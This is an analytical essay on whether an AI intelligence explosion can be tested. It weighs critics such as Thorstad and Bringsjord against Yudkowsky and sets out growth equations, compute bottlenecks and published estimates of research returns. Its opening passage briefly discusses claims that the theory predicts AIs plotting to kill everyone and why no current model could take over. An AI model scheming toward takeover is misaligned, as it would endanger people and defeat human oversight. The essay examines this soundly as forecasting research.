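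Two of these complaints are hard to reconcile. If the theory predicts nothing about present-day AI, then well-behaved chatbots can't count against it. Yet Barnett and colleagues think it most naturally predicts AIs that plot to kill everyone, and they point out that we rarely, if ever, catch one. In that case, the theory did make a prediction, and it failed. Both complaints can be right only if the theory's defenders reinterpret it after each failure. Barnett and colleagues allege this but quote no earlier prediction that Yudkowsky later reinterpreted, so readers who want to check the allegation have to find examples themselves.

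The cookies are a weak comparison too. We trust the colleague because we know a great deal about people who bring cookies to work, hardly any of whom are poisoners, and nobody has a record like that for superintelligent AI. (Of course, if an AI's friendliness is poor evidence that it is safe, it is no evidence at all that it is dangerous.)

S.K., a LessWrong user who annotated the essay line by line, suggests that nobody has caught an AI plotting because no current model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. This may be true, but it tends to support the complaint, because it implies that the absence of plots can't count against the theory until a model is strong enough for one to succeed. S.K.'s stronger example is GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, which is hard to explain as a human drive. The two sides ought at least to make different predictions about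 oddities like that.

When someone reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that logical arguments are also evidence. If a person can work out how a more capable AI might deceive its trainers, we have a reason to worry even though current models can't do it. The objection is correct but incomplete. Engineers do condemn bridges based on calculations, but they trust those calculations because people have tested steel. Likewise, a premise about what training does to neural networks needs evidence from neural networks.

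In an older exchange in the comments on the LessWrong post *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a user called 1a3orn complained that MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, was more than 99% sure of doom yet made no unusual predictions about what would happen before it. We would expect someone who foresaw an asteroid strike to tell us where in the sky to look. Another commenter, who had published a scenario of AI progress two years earlier, gave a more ambitious reply, that "falsifiability is symmetric".

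The commenter's example was a dog in a burning room. Some people say the fire will grow and kill the dog. If others say the fire will go out, the two groups can soon find out who is right. But if the others agree that the fire will grow and expect the dog to survive somehow, the groups can't find out who is right until the end. Each forecast is then unfalsifiable relative to the other, so neither group can use unfalsifiability as a reason to prefer its own view.

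This is correct about forecasts that agree on everything until the end. It doesn't apply to "some day" and "never", because waiting can't refute "some day" but an explosion would refute "never". It also doesn't justify great confidence. If no observation so far separates two views, a person who is 99% sure of one must have got that certainty from somewhere else, and has much more to explain than someone who puts the danger at 5%. 1a3orn was entitled to ask where the certainty came from.

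People who disagree about the intelligence explosion often expect the same events up to the point where it would begin. A believer and a sceptic may both expect AI to do more of the research every year, and disagree only about what will happen once AI does all of it. Until then, the sceptic's forecast of steady progress is as hard to refute as the believer's forecast of an explosion.

A claim that nobody can test today may still be true. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte used the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something people could never discover. Within about thirty years astronomers were working it out from starlight, and found hydrogen that had been there all along. Being untestable isn't evidence against a claim, because the claim's denial is equally untestable and the two can't both be false.

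### Peeks through the closet door

In 2016, Yudkowsky offered Horgan indirect evidence by considering several reasons to expect self-improvement to fizzle and asking what else would already look different if those reasons were right.

One of these reasons is that people can't build anything much cleverer than themselves. He argued that if this were generally true, chess programs should have become much harder to improve once they passed the best human players, but they didn't.

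Plebe and Perconti think chess is a very marginal part of intelligence, and describe Deep Blue as a machine that looked up positions in a database of about 700,000 grandmaster games. In fact, the old games helped mainly with openings, and most of Deep Blue's strength came from searching through possible future moves. Whether chess is marginal matters little to Yudkowsky's immediate point, since a single clear exception refutes a general rule that people can't build anything better than themselves. It matters a good deal if chess is supposed to tell us about AI research.

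Bringsjord and colleagues have a better objection. They see nothing impressive in a machine that wins by having faster hardware, because we have long known that examining every possible continuation would produce perfect chess. As a rough rule, each doubling of a program's computing power has added a similar number of rating points, so ratings could rise steadily only if computing power grew exponentially. That counts as diminishing returns if you measure the points gained per processor, but not if you look only at the rise in ratings.

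A later program comes closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and overtook one of the strongest existing programs within hours. It passed the human level without slowing down, then levelled off at a strength no person has ever reached. The analogy is only partial, because AlphaZero was not redesigning its own learning method.

Another reason to expect a fizzle is that cleverer algorithms may need more and more adjustment for less and less gain, and human intelligence may already be near the limit. Yudkowsky replies that a mutation that helps its carriers only a tiny amount will not spread through a whole species, so each mutation that made our ancestors cleverer must have given them a substantial advantage. He adds that our ancestors did not need exponentially bigger brains, since ours are only about three times the size of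 a chimpanzee's.

He overstates the genetics, because mutations with no benefit sometimes spread through a species by chance. Chance alone wouldn't assemble a better brain, though, so a weaker version of the argument still holds. A more serious problem is that natural selection favours surviving offspring, not intelligence itself. If our ancestors were competing mainly with one another, being slightly cleverer than the neighbours may have been very valuable. Smaller and smaller gains in intelligence could then have brought the same advantage in offspring.

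Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, whose work Chalmers discusses, raised a further difficulty. They raised it against the related argument that people can produce AI by artificial evolution because natural evolution produced us. Intelligence may have evolved on hardly any planets, but anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live on one of them. We would therefore find a long run of successful brain improvements in our past whether such runs are common or very rare. Chalmers thinks octopuses help to answer this difficulty, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours and we would be here to ask the question without it. Even so, he gave the evolutionary evidence only a secondary role. The history of natural selection also contains no example of Good's loop, because selection didn't work any better once it had produced cleverer animals.

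Yudkowsky also gave physical evidence. Signals travel along nerve fibres at about a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, gives off around a million times the minimum heat that physics requires for an irreversible step of computation at room temperature. He asked why the brain's software should be any closer to the limit than its hardware. He added that human intelligence is the lowest level that suffices to build a computer, since if a lower level were enough, we would have built computers when we were at that level.

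This is good evidence that minds could be much better than ours. The remark about the lowest level is especially persuasive, because it would be a strange coincidence if the first minds able to build computers were also close to the best possible. But it doesn't show that better minds would be easy to build. Bringsjord and colleagues observed in 2012 that silicon already moved information so fast that the brain looked like "a disoriented caterpillar" by comparison, yet machines still couldn't program as well as a mediocre novice. By then, faster hardware had been available for decades without producing a better mind than ours.

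These observations are strong evidence against the idea that nothing could be cleverer than people. They are much weaker evidence on whether each improvement to an AI would enable another of the same size, because we would expect strong chess programs, clever apes and slow neurons even if self-improvement tapered off somewhat above the human level. Yudkowsky also picked facts that everyone already knew, which is easier than naming a future observation that would count against his view.

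### Whether the belief is an act of faith

Bringsjord and colleagues go further than calling the evidence thin. They argue that believers in the Singularity are fideists, people who think one ought to believe something despite having little or no evidence for it. Their reasoning, which they apply to the arrival within a century of machines vastly more intelligent than us, is this:

1. The event is weighty, unseen and remote in time, like the miracles of Christianity.
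2. Belief in such an event can rest on a valid argument whose premises are each at least probable, on direct perception, or on faith.
3. Nobody has perceived such machines.
4. The main argument for expecting them has premises that are not even probable.
5. So the belief rests on faith.

They state plainly that this doesn't make the Singularity false. (An abstract with the same title was ruder. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) concluded that unless people welcome the belief as a religious view "of the lowest order", nobody should take it seriously.)

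Nearly everything depends on the fourth step, which refers to Good's argument as Chalmers later tidied it up. In that argument, people will create human-level AI, that AI will create something better, and the better AI will create something far better still. Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that human minds may do things no ordinary computer could do, however long it ran, in which case computers would never catch up. They are right that nobody has strictly ruled this out, so the first premise isn't certain, but that doesn't make it improbable.

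Chalmers had answered a related argument by Bringsjord. He saw little reason to think that human minds have powers beyond those of ordinary computers. If they do, some natural process presumably supplies those powers, and engineers could use it too. An AI that can handle physical objects might also build a kind of machine that it could never be itself. In any case, if our minds are ordinary computers, then such computers range at least from the minds of mice to Einstein's, and nothing suggests that Einstein's was near the top of the range.

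The other grounds for the fourth step were observations anyone could make in 2012. A sharp toddler could converse far better than any computer, and no machine could turn the mathematical description of a simple function into a program, as beginners in computer science do. Language models now hold conversations and write programs, and Anthropic gives them a growing share of its own development work. If the earlier failures were evidence against human-level AI, these successes have to be evidence for it. A belief that can gain and lose support in this way need not be an article of faith.

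Bringsjord and colleagues also complain that believers can't say how superhuman intelligence differs from human intelligence. They searched the literature for an answer and found none, and they don't accept speed as one. They would call machines that coordinated every car on the planet "just fast processors". The complaint may be fair against grander visions of superintelligence, but speed is enough for Good's loop. If a machine improves AI exactly as a good laboratory would, but does a year's work in a week, its successor still arrives fifty-one weeks sooner.

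Bringsjord and colleagues think that anyone who believes in the Singularity should have an outright proof of it. But they would drop the charge of fideism against a believer whose argument had premises that were each merely probable. That test is too easy to pass in one respect. If each of the three premises is 60% probable given the ones before it, the probabilities multiply, and the argument makes its conclusion only about 22% probable. Each premise would have to be about 79% probable to make the conclusion as likely as not.

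When Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he might become a superintelligent cyborg, Yudkowsky made the general point that adding a detail can make a story more convincing, although it can only make it less likely. He cited a 1982 experiment in which one group of forecasting experts estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete breakdown of diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union, while a separate group estimated the probability of the breakdown alone. The first group gave the higher probability.

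Someone who multiplies the probabilities of the steps and gets 22% can consider an intelligence explosion a serious possibility without relying on faith. Being sure of it takes more justification, and a sceptic can press the point without mentioning miracles. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported well enough. Defenders could answer by stating how quickly AI would have to improve itself and then showing that it does.

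## What an intelligence explosion requires, in measurable terms

One number, k, is the simplest way to state how quickly AI would have to improve itself. Each improvement makes possible another k times as large. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) borrowed the letter from nuclear physics, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a reactor produces.

Suppose the first improvement is worth 10 units. If k is 0.8, the next is worth 8 and the one after that 6.4. The total reaches about 45 after ten rounds and never passes 50. If k is 1.2, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on. The total passes 250 in the tenth round and 1,800 in the twentieth, and it has no upper limit.

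Yudkowsky calls the outcome a "fizzle" if k is below 1, "combustion" if it is slightly above 1, and an "explosion" if it is well above 1. Combustion would speed up the economy gradually, giving people some chance to react. In an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Hard Takeoff*, he doubted that diminishing returns would be exactly strong enough to produce such a gradual rise. He also doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a sudden one. A commenter objected that someone who can't make quantitative predictions can't call the gradual rise unlikely. The objection is fair, because calling it unlikely requires an estimate of how often k would be near 1.

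Measuring k is hard because intelligence has no natural units. In chess, a program that doubles its odds of beating a given opponent gains about 120 points on the Elo rating scale. If each new version doubles those odds, every gain in Elo points is the same size, so k is 1. Measured in odds, the same progress goes from 2 to 4 to 8, so each gain is twice the last and k is 2. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this makes it unclear whether progress in chess has been linear or exponential, and general measures of AI progress have the same problem.

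### The growth equation

Economists measure the level of software, A, by its efficiency. If new software does the same job as the old with half the computing power, A has doubled. They can then ask whether a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible, meaning one produced by better algorithms, data and methods alone, with the stock of hardware held fixed.

The equation they use comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on technological progress in general. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it like this:

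dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and E is the amount of research effort, whether people or machines supply it.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams may unknowingly try the same idea, so doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.7, for example, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.6 times as fast.

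The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time A doubles. A laboratory that was improving its software by 10% a year would manage only 5% once the software was twice as efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

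A company that relies on people can keep its growth rate up only by hiring more of them. If AI does all the research, however, better software supplies the extra researchers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives:

growth rate ∝ A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ − β) = A^(β(r − 1)), where r = λ/β

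The quantity r is the returns to research effort. If it is above 1, the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress accelerates. If it is exactly 1, the two cancel and growth is steady. If it is below 1, growth slows down. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but both pass 1 at the same point.)

If β is 1, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by about 1.15 when r is 1.2, and by about 0.87 when r is 0.8. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, then take a little under three years if r is 1.2, five years if it is 1, and ten years if it is 0.8. With r at 1.2, progress after ten doublings is only four times as fast as at the start. An r slightly above 1 would therefore make the rise self-sustaining, but not necessarily fast enough for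 most people to call it an explosion.

The outcome also depends on how fast progress is when the loop closes. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a nonprofit research group, argues that soon after AI can do all the research, a company could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. In the example where r is 0.8, λ is also 0.8, so a hundredfold increase in researchers would make progress about forty times as fast. The ten doublings would then take about three months instead of ten years, even though progress would be slowing throughout. In theory, then, progress could still be much faster for a time with r below 1.

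People can estimate r before AI does all the research. If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, E^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate, so r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r was 1.5. Published central estimates fall on both sides of 1.

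While people still do some of the research, whether the loop sustains itself depends on more than r. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply r by two other numbers. The first is how many percent more capable AI becomes when its software becomes 1% more efficient, and the second is how many percent research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable. The loop sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1. If r is 1.5 and the other numbers are 1 and 0.5, the product is 0.75, so AI speeds up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. But the 0.5 can rise as AI takes over more of the research.

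### What can stop the loop when r is above 1

AI laboratories run experiments to find out which ideas work, and experiments need chips. If a company gained a million automated researchers but no new chips, most of the researchers might be left waiting for results. This is called a compute bottleneck, a limit on progress set by the computing power available for experiments, regardless of the number of researchers.

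How severe a bottleneck is depends on the elasticity of substitution, an economic measure of how easily one input can replace another. A bakery with one oven can make more bread by hiring bakers to keep the oven full, but once it is always full, more bakers can't increase output. If the elasticity is below 1, there is a limit like this. If it is 1 or more, extra bakers always increase output, although each may add less than the one before.

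Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the maximum speed of software progress if researchers and computing power had equal weight in the formula. With an elasticity of 0.7, an estimate for labour and machinery in American manufacturing, software could improve at most about six times as fast as it does now, even with unlimited superhuman researchers. With an elasticity of about 0.83, the limit would be 32 times. Near the limit, adding researchers speeds up progress by almost nothing, while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows even if r is above 1.

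Forethought doubts that factories are a good guide. The factory estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers much cleverer. And the scarce input may be experiments, which need less compute as software becomes more efficient.

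A sceptic can object that experiments are informative only if they are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which keep growing. Forethought answers that the number of such large experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow. This is some evidence against a severe bottleneck, but the number of researchers was also growing quickly, which may have hidden the bottleneck's effect. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Whether such an explosion is possible therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Laboratories could test this by making predictions from small models and checking them against large ones.

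Long training runs could also slow the loop. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows why the length of each round matters. Its k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky explains that the number rose this slowly because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that appear after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

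Ord uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go round the loop once. The growth equation leaves this out because it treats improvement as continuous. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the equation predicts that software will become infinitely efficient in a little under four years. Ord shows that this can't happen if there is any minimum generation time, since only a finite number of rounds can take place before a given date and each adds a finite amount. For efficiency to become infinite, the rounds would have to shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on would meet this condition, because together they never take more than four years. Getting steadily shorter is not always enough, since the total length of rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on grows without limit.

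Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over from people, then settle into a very fast exponential, and finally level off.

Hardly anyone expected AI to become infinitely good, so this result is less damaging to the idea of an intelligence explosion than it may sound. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If each round took three months and doubled the software's efficiency, that efficiency would still increase sixteenfold in a year. Forethought suggests that more efficient algorithms would shorten the runs. This is reasonable, but a laboratory that uses an efficiency gain to finish training sooner can't also use it to train a bigger model.

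### Why capability and efficiency both have to improve

The growth equation assumes that enough copies of a weak researcher can do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. So Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

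Suppose AI becomes ever more efficient, but people still have to do 10% of the tasks in research. If no task can make up for another, a laboratory can put all its people on that 10% and get at most ten times as much research done as before. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so that doing more of one partly makes up for doing less of another, the limit is a hundred times. In either case, however efficient AI becomes, the only way to raise the limit is to reduce the share of tasks that people have to do.

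Suppose instead that AI learns to do more of the tasks without becoming more efficient. A laboratory employs 1,000 people and has enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. The laboratory never has more than the equivalent of 2,000 researchers, however many tasks its AI can do, because the same chips are spread over more tasks. With a fixed workforce and ideas getting harder to find, growth slows.

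A software-driven explosion therefore requires both of these conditions to hold:

- Efficiency: λη/β > 1
- Capability: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

A stands for the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ. If A measures efficiency itself, η is 1 and the efficiency condition is the familiar r > 1. The smaller of the two quantities determines whether progress accelerates in the long run, so a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

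In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even if AI never takes over every research task, provided that the share left to humans keeps shrinking fast enough. Observers therefore need to measure how fast that share is shrinking. Nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the shrinkage from AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts.

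If AI writes better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts this as a gain in efficiency, though most people would call the AI more capable. The model covers only the computing power that runs automated researchers. It leaves out the chips that a laboratory needs for experiments and training, and a shortage of these could stop the explosion even if both conditions hold.

### Thorstad's objections

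Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI could keep improving itself as fast as an intelligence explosion requires. Four of them correspond to something in these models.

| Objection | Where it enters | When it would stop an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence | Nowhere; it concerns how probable the claim is before anyone measures anything | It can't by itself |
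| Good ideas become harder to find | β | If β is larger than λ, so that r is below 1 |
| Bottlenecks | The elasticity of substitution, the human share of tasks, and the generation time | If progress reaches a ceiling after a modest speed-up |
| Physical constraints | An upper limit on A | If the limit is only a few doublings away |
| Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power | The assumption that E rises in proportion to A | If research effort rises much less than A does |

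Thorstad compares the search for ideas to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. The remaining fish are harder to catch no matter who is fishing, so replacing human researchers with machines won't prevent the slowdown. He is right, but the growth equation already includes this effect, and his main example shows that it need not rule out an intelligence explosion. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued because companies did about eighteen times as much research, which is a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so r for chips was about 5 even though ideas were getting much harder to find.

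The figure isn't a forecast for AI. It includes spending on equipment, whereas a software-driven explosion would add only researchers, and r would be lower for researchers alone. Chips also didn't do the research that improved them, so the feedback loop was never complete. Still, the figure shows that an r above 1 is not extraordinary in itself. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is more persuasive against the claim that AI will eventually exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice.

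Thorstad's point about intelligence and computing power draws on a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If effective research labour grew only as the square root of A, r would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. Whether some of the gains in the survey count as linear depends on the scale used to measure them, as with Elo ratings in chess. A laboratory can also use more efficient software to run more copies of the same AI without making it more intelligent. But extra copies help only with Tadepalli's efficiency condition. Thorstad's point still counts against the capability condition, because if an AI can't do a task at all, running more copies of it won't help.

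Physical limits matter less at first in a software-driven explosion than in one that needs better chips, but they must eventually bring r below 1. Nobody knows how many doublings are possible before that happens. Thorstad is right that fast growth has to last, and he cites a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. David Chalmers had argued for sustained improvement by noting that Alan Turing could design much more than an average person could. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when most of the easy ideas were still available.

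Ord's mathematics supports him here. Whether growth runs away depends on returns over the whole course of the process, so no measurement over a limited range can settle it. For example, an r of 0.8 today is unfavourable, but it could rise later if AI opened up a new line of research.

Thorstad thinks it "should be uncontroversial" that the singularity hypothesis is false. His objections don't justify that much confidence, because most of them concern quantities that could fall on either side of the threshold. But they do show that anyone who expects an explosion has to give reasons to think that r will stay above 1, that the ceilings are high, and that many more doublings are possible.

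### What the model leaves out

Treating all software as one quantity, A, ignores that AI may be better at improving some parts than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI helps to improve. If each uses half the computing power, making one of them infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole system. Progress would speed up and then stall, which they call a "growth spurt". Someone who measured r during the spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

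Keeping hardware fixed leaves out another loop, in which more capable AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if better software alone couldn't, although building factories and power stations takes much longer than changing an algorithm. The equation also doesn't allow for a government or company deciding to stop. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked such equations against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

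Even if we forecast A correctly, we would not know what happens to the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve AI, which is all the loop requires, from the broad abilities that affect economic output. A computer can often check within hours whether a new algorithm is faster, so AI can practise on such problems and improve quickly. It is much harder to check whether a hospital is well run or a new product will sell. AI could therefore keep improving at AI research while most other work changed slowly.

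Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that surpassed people in general might not speed up technology very much, because it would still have to wait for experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulators. But Ord points out that if AI made its own development ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade's worth of AI progress every year.

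## What the measurements show so far

Most published estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are so close to 1 that a modest change in the data would move them to the other side. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for chess programs in 2024. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated it for computer vision, in which software learns to recognise images. In a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Parker Whitfill covered computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Tadepalli collects most of these results and adds an estimate based mainly on the cost of running language models.

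| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1. But Chan and colleagues give Ho and Whitfill's ranges as 90% intervals, whereas Tadepalli's is a 95% interval. At 95%, the range for language models would probably extend slightly below 1 too.

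The further r is above 1, the faster progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if AI took over all the research, r stayed at about 1.4 (roughly the average of Ho and Whitfill's results), and nothing else slowed progress. They start from an estimate that software efficiency now doubles every four and a half months. Each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, and after a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as today.

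They set λ, which measures how much extra researchers help, at 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is odd, because teams duplicate one another's work, so we would expect λ to be below 1. But setting λ to 1 and keeping the same r only lengthens the year and a half to nearly two years. Changing r matters much more. With Tadepalli's r of 1.07 and λ still at 1, progress would take more than seven years to become ten times as fast, which many people wouldn't call an explosion.

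### Where a figure like 1.07 comes from

Tadepalli divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. He estimates that software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year (1.33 doublings), while staff numbers at leading laboratories grow by a factor of about 2.4 (1.24 doublings). The ratio is therefore 1.07.

The efficiency figure combines four measurements that differ widely. The most relevant one tracks the price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, efficiency rose by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Using this measurement alone would make r about 1.36.

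The lowest measurement comes from an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They explained a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but almost all of it came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. The changes that help equally at every size made software only about 2.6 times as efficient over those eleven years. That gain alone would make r about 0.1.

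The low figure may be the right one. A software-driven intelligence explosion has to happen with a fixed stock of chips, and some past improvements may have worked only because laboratories kept building bigger models. Chan and colleagues give this as one reason existing estimates of r may be too high. But Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that laboratories had little reason to look for improvements that would work without more chips, because they expected to have more every year. If they are right, the historical record understates what researchers could find if they couldn't get more chips.

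The figure for research effort is also uncertain. With the efficiency figure held fixed, Tadepalli's range for staff growth gives values of r from 0.8 to 1.44. The two growth rates also cover different periods, since the staff figures begin in late 2022 and the price figures in April 2024.

Ho and Whitfill used published research to measure effort, so their estimate of r depends on which research they count. Language models depend on a technique called residual connections, which came from computer vision, so counting only papers about language leaves out some of the work that made the models possible. The true r is higher than their estimate if that outside work grew more slowly than the work they counted, and lower if it grew faster.

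They also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power, which put r slightly below 1. But all these figures assume that only ideas are in short supply. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute. If a laboratory gets more automated researchers but no more chips, and the two can partly replace each other, they think r should be cut to about a third of its value. That would lower their own estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, below every central value in the table.

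### The experiments nobody has run

Ho and Whitfill concluded that researchers had learned most of what they could from historical statistics and needed experiments to advance the debate. They proposed giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful innovations each team produced. If teams with little compute did nearly as well as those with more, a shortage of chips would do little to slow automated research.

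They also wanted researchers to test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, and to find out how much software progress comes from better data. Data matters because even a million automated researchers inventing algorithms could still have to wait for people, or for slow measurements of the physical world, to supply new data. Ho and Whitfill admitted that some of these experiments would need as much compute as the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford.

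Some of this work has been done, including Gundlach's retraining experiment and research at the University of Chicago's XLab. Henry Josephson described the XLab research in a guest post for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), where he asks whether algorithms could improve quickly without more chips. His team's findings make an intelligence explosion seem less likely, because he reports that the improvements that help most in large models are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate.

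In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the experiment with random budgets among the data they wanted. They note that it would be expensive and suggest using AI researchers instead of human ones. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. A company could do that in a week, but managers' guesses would be much weaker evidence than a trial.

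### Two answers from the same companies

Without such experiments, researchers have to infer the importance of compute from what companies buy. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) gathered figures on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data set has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

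Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it will respond by buying so much more compute that it spends a larger share of its budget on it. The data fit this pattern, and Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. A value above 1 means extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, so an explosion remains possible if r is high enough.

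But perhaps researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest current models, rather than compute as such. Those models grew faster than compute got cheaper. If so, the price of an experiment rose relative to wages, and companies kept paying it, as they would if experiments had no substitute. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

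An explosion could still happen in that case if ideas became easier to find as software improved. But then a fixed number of human researchers could cause one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to support firm conclusions from either model. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The model based on experiments therefore assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the things that had to be measured. Whitfill and Wu warn that this model's result could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training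 runs 10%. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The model in which compute is replaceable has the better data but fails a simple check. If it were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the result, but doing so changes it completely. Josephson's finding also suggests that large experiments are hard to do without. However, Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones. The evidence leans towards compute being a real constraint, but there is too little of it to tell how tight the constraint is. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of how far researchers and experiments can replace each other, and the 27 observations are not enough to produce one.

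### Tadepalli's simulation

Tadepalli tested how much the uncertainty in his inputs matters. He drew a value for each input at random from ranges meant to span the published evidence, then checked whether AI's efficiency and capability would both improve fast enough for an explosion. He repeated this 200,000 times. Both improved fast enough in 49% of the draws. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%.

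Tadepalli measured how fast AI is improving by its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR, the testing organisation, found that this had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more compute. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. That is more than three times the rate needed for an intelligence explosion, but the estimate depends on 96 test tasks being a fair sample of the work in an AI laboratory.

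Tadepalli says that the 49% figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Different ranges for the inputs would give a different percentage. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which would make an explosion less likely, and the possibility that AI becomes better than any person at choosing what to research, which would make one more likely.

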